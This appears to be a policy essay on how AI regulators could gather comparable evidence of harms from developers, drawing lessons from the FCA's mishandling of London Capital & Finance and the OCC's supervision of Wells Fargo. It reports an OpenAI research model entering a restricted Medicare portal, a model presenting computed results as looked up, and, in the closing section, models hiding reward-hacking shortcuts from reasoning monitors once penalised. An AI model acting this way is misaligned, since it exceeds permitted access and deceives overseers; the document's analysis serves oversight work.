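Congress may add stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have AI models evaluated and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These evaluators could ask every developer the same question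 and see the records behind each answer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

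OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority with legal power over the bank, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Access like an employee's also may not include users' conversations, which a company may restrict even for its own staff.

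METR now works inside both companies, so it could ask each the same question. It might have trouble publishing the comparison, because either company could regard its failure rates as confidential. Evaluators could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which figures they intend to publish, so that readers would notice if one was missing.

### A request that developers could answer

A regulator that asks developers how they monitor for harm will mostly receive descriptions of policies. Published documents won't make up for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers are inconsistent about publishing model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations.

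Developers' existing statistics may not be comparable either. OpenAI's figure for possible signs of suicidal thinking was three times as high when counted by weekly users as when counted by messages. Two companies with identical chatbots could therefore publish very different figures if one counted users and the other counted messages.

A regulator could get comparable answers by asking every developer to do the following:

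1. Draw 100,000 random conversations from the same week, and state which products and users the sample leaves out.
2. Run the same AI judge on them, with the same instructions, and report the number of cases per 100,000 replies.
3. Run the judge on a set of conversations from the regulator that contain known faults, to check how many it catches.
4. Have independent reviewers read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged conversations, chosen at random.
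5. List every fault discovered in the past year that no test had been looking for, with the date of the first sign, the date of the fix and how the company found it.

Developers could do most of this without giving the regulator any private conversations. But unless an embedded evaluator could watch them draw the sample, the regulator would have to trust them to do it honestly, as the FCA trusted lenders to choose representative loans.

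The list of surprises would probably be the most useful part for finding unanticipated harms. If one developer reports that its model uses a search tool to do arithmetic and presents the result as something it looked up, the others can check for the same behaviour the next day. The regulator could also see which methods tend to find faults first. But a developer that looks harder will have a longer list, so the regulator should not treat its length as a measure of safety.

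### Too few developers, too much alike

Suppose four chatbot developers reply, and the two that train their models on users' ratings have the most sycophantic models. This is only weak evidence against training on ratings, because even if ratings made no difference, those two would have the most sycophantic models one time in six. With 20 developers, ten of which used ratings, the same pattern would occur by chance only about one time in 185,000.

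A regulator could measure each company's rate more precisely by collecting more conversations from the same four companies, but that would not solve this problem. The companies also differ in their users, training data and standing instructions, and four companies are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

If all four developers train on ratings, the regulator has no comparison group like the lenders that paid flat fees, so it needs a standard from outside the industry, as with GAP insurance. It could, for example, give the same personal problems to the chatbots and to trained human advisers, and compare how often each group challenges a bad plan.

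Counting the companies that use AI, instead of those that develop it, can overstate how many different models are in use. Outside suppliers had developed the models in 30% of the uses ASIC reviewed, and all of the models at four firms. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses. If ten banks run their chatbots on the same model, a fault in that model may affect all ten. Comparing the banks can still show how each bank's instructions and checks change the results.

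### When an older version can replace a competitor

To find out whether a change to a model made things worse, a regulator can often learn more by comparing the model with its previous version than with a competitor's model. The developer can test both versions on the same conversations with the same judge, or randomly assign users to one of them. The developer also has enough conversations to detect small differences. Suppose a fault rises from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations per version, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 700,000 per version, there would be about 70 cases in the old version and 105 in the new one, a difference that would rarely happen by chance if the true rates were equal.

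Outsiders can do this too, though less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank five successive OpenAI models on each kind of fault, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings in real use.

Comparing versions shows that something changed, but often not why. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes. A developer can separate their effects by training versions that each leave out one change, which costs more but avoids being limited to four companies. None of these comparisons will reveal a fault present since the first version.

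A regulator can also compare how much each developer has improved, even if they use different judges. Suppose one developer's rate falls from 40 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies between two versions of its model, and another's falls from 200 to 100. The regulator can't conclude that the second developer's model is worse, because its judge may be stricter. But if each judge catches the same share of cases in the new version as in the old, and raises few false alarms, both developers have halved how often the fault occurs.

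If false alarms are common, they will hide part of the improvement. The regulator can correct for this if reviewers have read enough flagged conversations from both versions to estimate how many were false alarms.

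## Why warnings are missed after they arrive

A regulator can hold good evidence of a harm for years without acting on it. Official inquiries into two financial scandals, one British and one American, traced individual warnings from the person who received them to the person who closed the case, and so show where regulators mishandled each one.

### Fifteen calls about London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the public at interest rates of up to 8% and said it lent the money to small businesses. Before it collapsed, it issued more than £237 million of bonds to 11,625 people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling of the Regulation* (2021). The FCA had authorised LCF only for other activities, from which it earned nothing in 2015 or 2016. Issuing its own bonds probably needed no authorisation. LCF still advertised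 that it was FCA-authorised, and many investors later said they would not have bought the bonds otherwise.

Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, investigated how the FCA had supervised LCF. Her *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) describes at least 15 calls that one member of the public made to the FCA's contact centre between July 2016 and February 2018. The caller had checked LCF's finances. LCF claimed to have lent £30 million to 160 businesses within months, but he could find only £8 in its bank account. The previous year it had only one borrower, which shared a director with LCF. He suggested that LCF might be a pyramid scam that paid interest out of new investors' money.

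The call handlers' notes left this out and recorded a question about whether LCF had the right permissions. On 28 July 2016, a supervisor received one of the cases, found that LCF had the right permissions, and closed the case the same day as "within risk tolerance". This reasonably answered the question in the notes, but the caller had raised a much more serious one. Handlers referred only three of the 15 calls to supervisors.

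Better notes did not prevent another warning from being missed. In July 2018 a handler wrote a detailed account of another call alleging irregularities, but a supervisor closed that case too because the concerns related to unregulated activities.

The FCA had evidence besides the calls. In January 2017 it received a copy of an anonymous letter to the police alleging that LCF had raised £30 million and "lent" it to related companies. After contacting the police, FCA staff decided that the letter was about a different firm with a similar name. They could not later produce a record of what the police had told them. Another FCA team, which checks advertisements, found LCF breaking the rules five times and made it correct the advertisements, but did not ask whether the pattern pointed to something worse.

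Some call handlers even reassured people. In March 2017, one told an investor's relative that the business appeared to be regulated and did not appear to be a scam.

The FCA acted only after LCF asked it to approve a prospectus for £250 million of new bonds. A team that included a qualified accountant noticed that the loan book had grown from £10 million to £130 million in two years without a single bad debt. The team raised this with supervisors in September 2018, but they gave the case low priority. In October an intelligence officer came across LCF in a report about another firm, and on 10 December the FCA arrived at LCF's offices unannounced. LCF had recently told the FCA that it was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month, so it probably took in another £30 million to £45 million in the three months after the team raised its concerns.

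### 700 cases at Wells Fargo

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as two million fake accounts, according to Fox Business' *Bank Regulator Rips Its Own Supervision of Wells Fargo Sales Practices*. The bank wanted to sell each household eight products, and employees were under extreme pressure to meet sales goals. Some forged signatures or moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look genuine. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in September 2016.

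*Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), an internal review by the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that examiners had been receiving the bank's internal reports since at least early 2010. Sales violations were the largest category of cases on the bank's ethics hotline. On 13 January 2010 examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, about 700 whistleblower cases of employees cheating to meet sales targets. She said the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The review found no evidence that anyone at the OCC had checked her explanation or looked for the cause of the complaints.

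Examiners came close to the problem several times:

| Date | What examiners had or planned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 hotline cases of various types | Checked how the bank had handled them |
| 2011 | A 66-day review of staff pay | Spent 20 days on the bank's own audits of pay |
| 2013 | A plan to test individual complaints | Made a "high-level" review and tested none of the allegations |
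| January 2014 | Press reports, and news of 30 dismissals | Added sales practices to the next year's plan |

The 30 dismissals seemed trivial to examiners because the bank had about 200,000 employees. But the number of people a bank catches and dismisses is a poor measure of how many customers it has harmed. The figure was also far too low. The OCC later alleged that the branch business had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct.

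In March 2010 the OCC ordered Wells Fargo to build a company-wide system for managing complaints, which might have exposed the problem. American Banker reported that the OCC extended the deadline twice and closed the matter in 2013, before the bank had fully complied. The OCC moved the unfinished work into a broader demand about risk management, and its 2016 order against the bank repeated the requirement.

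### How the warnings got lost

Both regulators kept their evidence in separate places. At the FCA, one team had the calls, another had the advertisements and a third was considering LCF's application for wider permissions. When the team with the prospectus asked in August 2018 whether there were any concerns about LCF, a colleague replied that there were no open cases. By then supervisors had been closing cases about the firm for two years. The OCC recorded whistleblower cases in three systems, but only one listed every case, and it did not include the final outcomes. Of the 14 cases about Wells Fargo sales passed to supervisors between 2012 and 2016, eight had no paperwork in the supervisors' files.

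The FCA knew about this weakness. In November 2015 its internal auditors found that contact centre staff treated similar reports differently and passed on only some of them. The auditors pointed out that supervisors might have seen a problem in several reports together even if no single one justified action.

Adding up the reports helps only if somebody has to act on the total. From June to October 2016, LCF was among the three most prominent firms in the contact centre's monthly summary of calls about investment products, but nobody had to explain why. The OCC's examiners likewise wrote in 2010 that they knew of no assessment of the risks of selling eight products per household, but they did not require the bank to do one.

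Staff also decided that the problem was someone else's responsibility. An FCA official who was considering LCF's application told Gloster that fraud was "principally a matter for the police", but the FCA could restrict an authorised firm or freeze its assets even when the suspected crime was in unregulated business. The OCC's examiners considered deposit accounts low risk because they do not cause banks to fail, but customers can be cheated even when the bank is not at risk. Unanticipated harms are especially likely to end up with no team responsible for them, since nobody had them in mind when dividing up the work.

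Examiners believed Wells Fargo partly because it had a good reputation. They recalled that its managers' explanations had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed", according to *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general. Tolstedt's explanation was plausible, because a busy hotline can mean that staff trust it. But examiners could have tested it by picking 30 of the sales cases at random and phoning the customers. The FCA made a similar mistake in June 2017, when a supervisor closed a case about LCF because the company's website explained how it would use investors' money. The caller had complained that he could find no evidence of the lending the website described.

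Both regulators were also short of time. The FCA had taken over regulation of about 50,000 consumer credit firms in 2014, and the OCC's examiners were busy with money laundering and mortgage foreclosures. Gloster accepted that the FCA had to set priorities, but not that this excused ignoring repeated allegations of fraud. A lack of staff better explains why nobody began a large investigation in 2016 than why nobody spent an hour on LCF's accounts.

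### What the regulators changed

The FCA accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it alone. Under these, call handlers were to pass on allegations of fraud even when they concerned unregulated business, staff were to learn how to spot warning signs in accounts, and the FCA was to keep everything it knew about a firm in one system that raises alerts automatically. The FCA's response to the *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* includes £98 million over three years for technology and skills, and tools to help staff "join the dots". These steps are sensible, but the amount spent measures activity and does not show that staff will take the next caller's warning seriously.

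The OCC introduced a single process in May 2017 for recording and following up whistleblower reports, and told examiners to analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year. Senators complained in *Letter to the Hon. Joseph Otting, Comptroller of the Currency* (2018) that the OCC had not carried out the recommendations of its own review. The OCC called this "completely inaccurate", according to Banking Exchange's *OCC fires back at Senate critics*, and later said it had dealt with all nine recommendations by June 2018.

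The inspector general looked at documents for two of the nine and confirmed that the new procedures existed, but did not test whether they worked. OCC officials also told the auditors that staff had 30 days to close a whistleblower case and usually met that deadline. Closing cases quickly is weak evidence of improvement, because the FCA closed one of its LCF cases on the day a supervisor received it.

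A regulator can test such changes by using mystery shopping on its own contact centre. A tester could phone in an invented but detailed allegation of fraud and see whether it reaches someone who reads the firm's accounts. The regulator could repeat the test every few months and publish the share of allegations that reach such a person.

A regulator should also check its call notes against the recordings. In the FCA's own review of the LCF calls, staff read the notes first and listened to a call only if the notes were thin or worrying. This would have missed calls in which the handler had recorded an allegation of fraud as a harmless query about permissions. Gloster's team found such calls by reading transcripts of a sample. An AI developer that searches summaries of conversations could miss harms in the same way if the model writing the summaries leaves out the sentence that matters.

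The FCA objected that Gloster was generalising from one firm. The FCA had checked 8,767 consumer contacts between 2015 and 2020 and found wrong advice in only about 2.5%. But most callers ask routine questions, so a contact centre could have that error rate while mishandling nearly every report of fraud. A more useful figure would be the share of fraud allegations that handlers escalated.

### Sorting 10,000 clusters of reports

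Any organisation that receives many reports has to set most of them aside. In an invented example, a developer groups its users' reports into 10,000 clusters, and 10 of these describe real problems. A filter catches 80% of the real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Real problems flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Share of flags that are real: 8 ÷ 508 ≈ 1.6%

A reviewer who works through these flags in random order has more than a one in three chance of finding no real problems in the first 60. After 60 false alarms in a row, a reviewer can easily start closing cases out of habit.

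A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. The table assumes that each further check is as accurate as the filter, and that a cluster stays on the list only if every check flags it:

| Checks | Real problems left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Two | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

One doubtful report about a firm means little, but three from unrelated sources can make a problem likely. In the LCF case, the evidence included the calls, the anonymous letter, the breaches of advertising rules and the firm's own accounts. The 15 calls from one person should count as roughly one source, because if he was mistaken in the first call, he was probably mistaken in the rest.

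Checks add much less when they share a weakness. If both reviewers read the same misleading summary, they will probably reach the same verdict, and the share of real problems will stay close to 1.6%.

Requiring three checks also misses half of the real problems. A developer should therefore use extra flags to decide what to investigate first, and keep clusters with only one flag on file so that a reviewer can see both if a similar report arrives six months later.

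Severity ranking changes the order in which staff read the 508 flags, but not how many are real. Suppose staff have time to investigate 50. In random order, they would expect to find 0.8 real problems. If ranking puts six of the eight real problems in the first 50, 12% of their investigations will find a real problem. This works only if real problems tend to look more serious than false alarms. Otherwise, ranking will not help staff find more of them, although it may still lead them to the most damaging ones first.

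The ranking also depends on what the summary contains. The FCA gave the July 2016 case about LCF a risk score of "medium-low", probably because the notes mentioned permissions but not a possible pyramid scam. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring the user's original words and adding an estimate of how many people the fault could affect.

The filter itself misses two of the ten real problems. They are among 9,492 unflagged clusters, so someone who read a random sample of 300 would have only about a 6% chance of finding either. The developer can instead plant known problems, as with AI judges, and count how many reach a person who can act on them.

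### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

The developer of an AI system often receives the warning first, and the people affected depend on it to pass the warning on. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, 12 weeks later, on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

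Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The government also had delays, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on officials' emails and texts.

The twelve weeks could be explained by slow monitoring, if OpenAI discovered the access in September, or by a failure in deciding whom to tell, if its monitoring had caught the access in June. To distinguish such cases, a supervisor should ask developers to record four dates for every incident: when it happened, when a person or system first noticed it, when it reached somebody with authority to act, and when the developer told those affected. Existing laws on reporting AI incidents are mostly narrow, so a supervisor may have to negotiate this in advance.

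The delay mattered even if nobody's health records leaked. Until September, OpenAI had not warned Services Australia of the weakness in the agency's portal, so the agency had less reason to look for other intruders who might have used it. The owner of a system is usually better placed than the developer to judge how much harm an incident did, though the developer may be right that it did little.

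### When a penalty removes the signal

A developer can also lose a warning by penalising the model for it. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is taking a shortcut to a high score. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tasks, and its reasoning reveals 20 of them. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every mention of a shortcut. In the next 100 tasks, the model takes shortcuts in 27, but its reasoning reveals only 5, so the number of hidden shortcuts rises from 10 to 22.

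A monitor that read only the reasoning would report that shortcuts had fallen by 75%, when they had fallen by 10%, from 30 to 27. The developer could see the difference only if it also detected shortcuts that the model had not mentioned.

If a regulator judged banks by the number of calls to their ethics hotlines, the easiest way for a bank to improve that number would be to discourage staff from calling. The OCC would have done better to treat the 700 cases as evidence, and to penalise Wells Fargo for the false accounts and for failing to deal with their cause.

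Developers still have to train models not to take shortcuts. They can do this by rewarding or penalising only the finished work, for example by checking whether a program solves the problem or just passes the visible tests. The reasoning may still become less informative, because a model rewarded for good-looking work can learn habits that affect how it reasons. So it makes sense to keep at least one way of detecting shortcuts out of training, and to compare its results regularly with what the model admits. If admissions fall while the independent measure stays the same, the model is still taking shortcuts and the developer has lost a warning of them.
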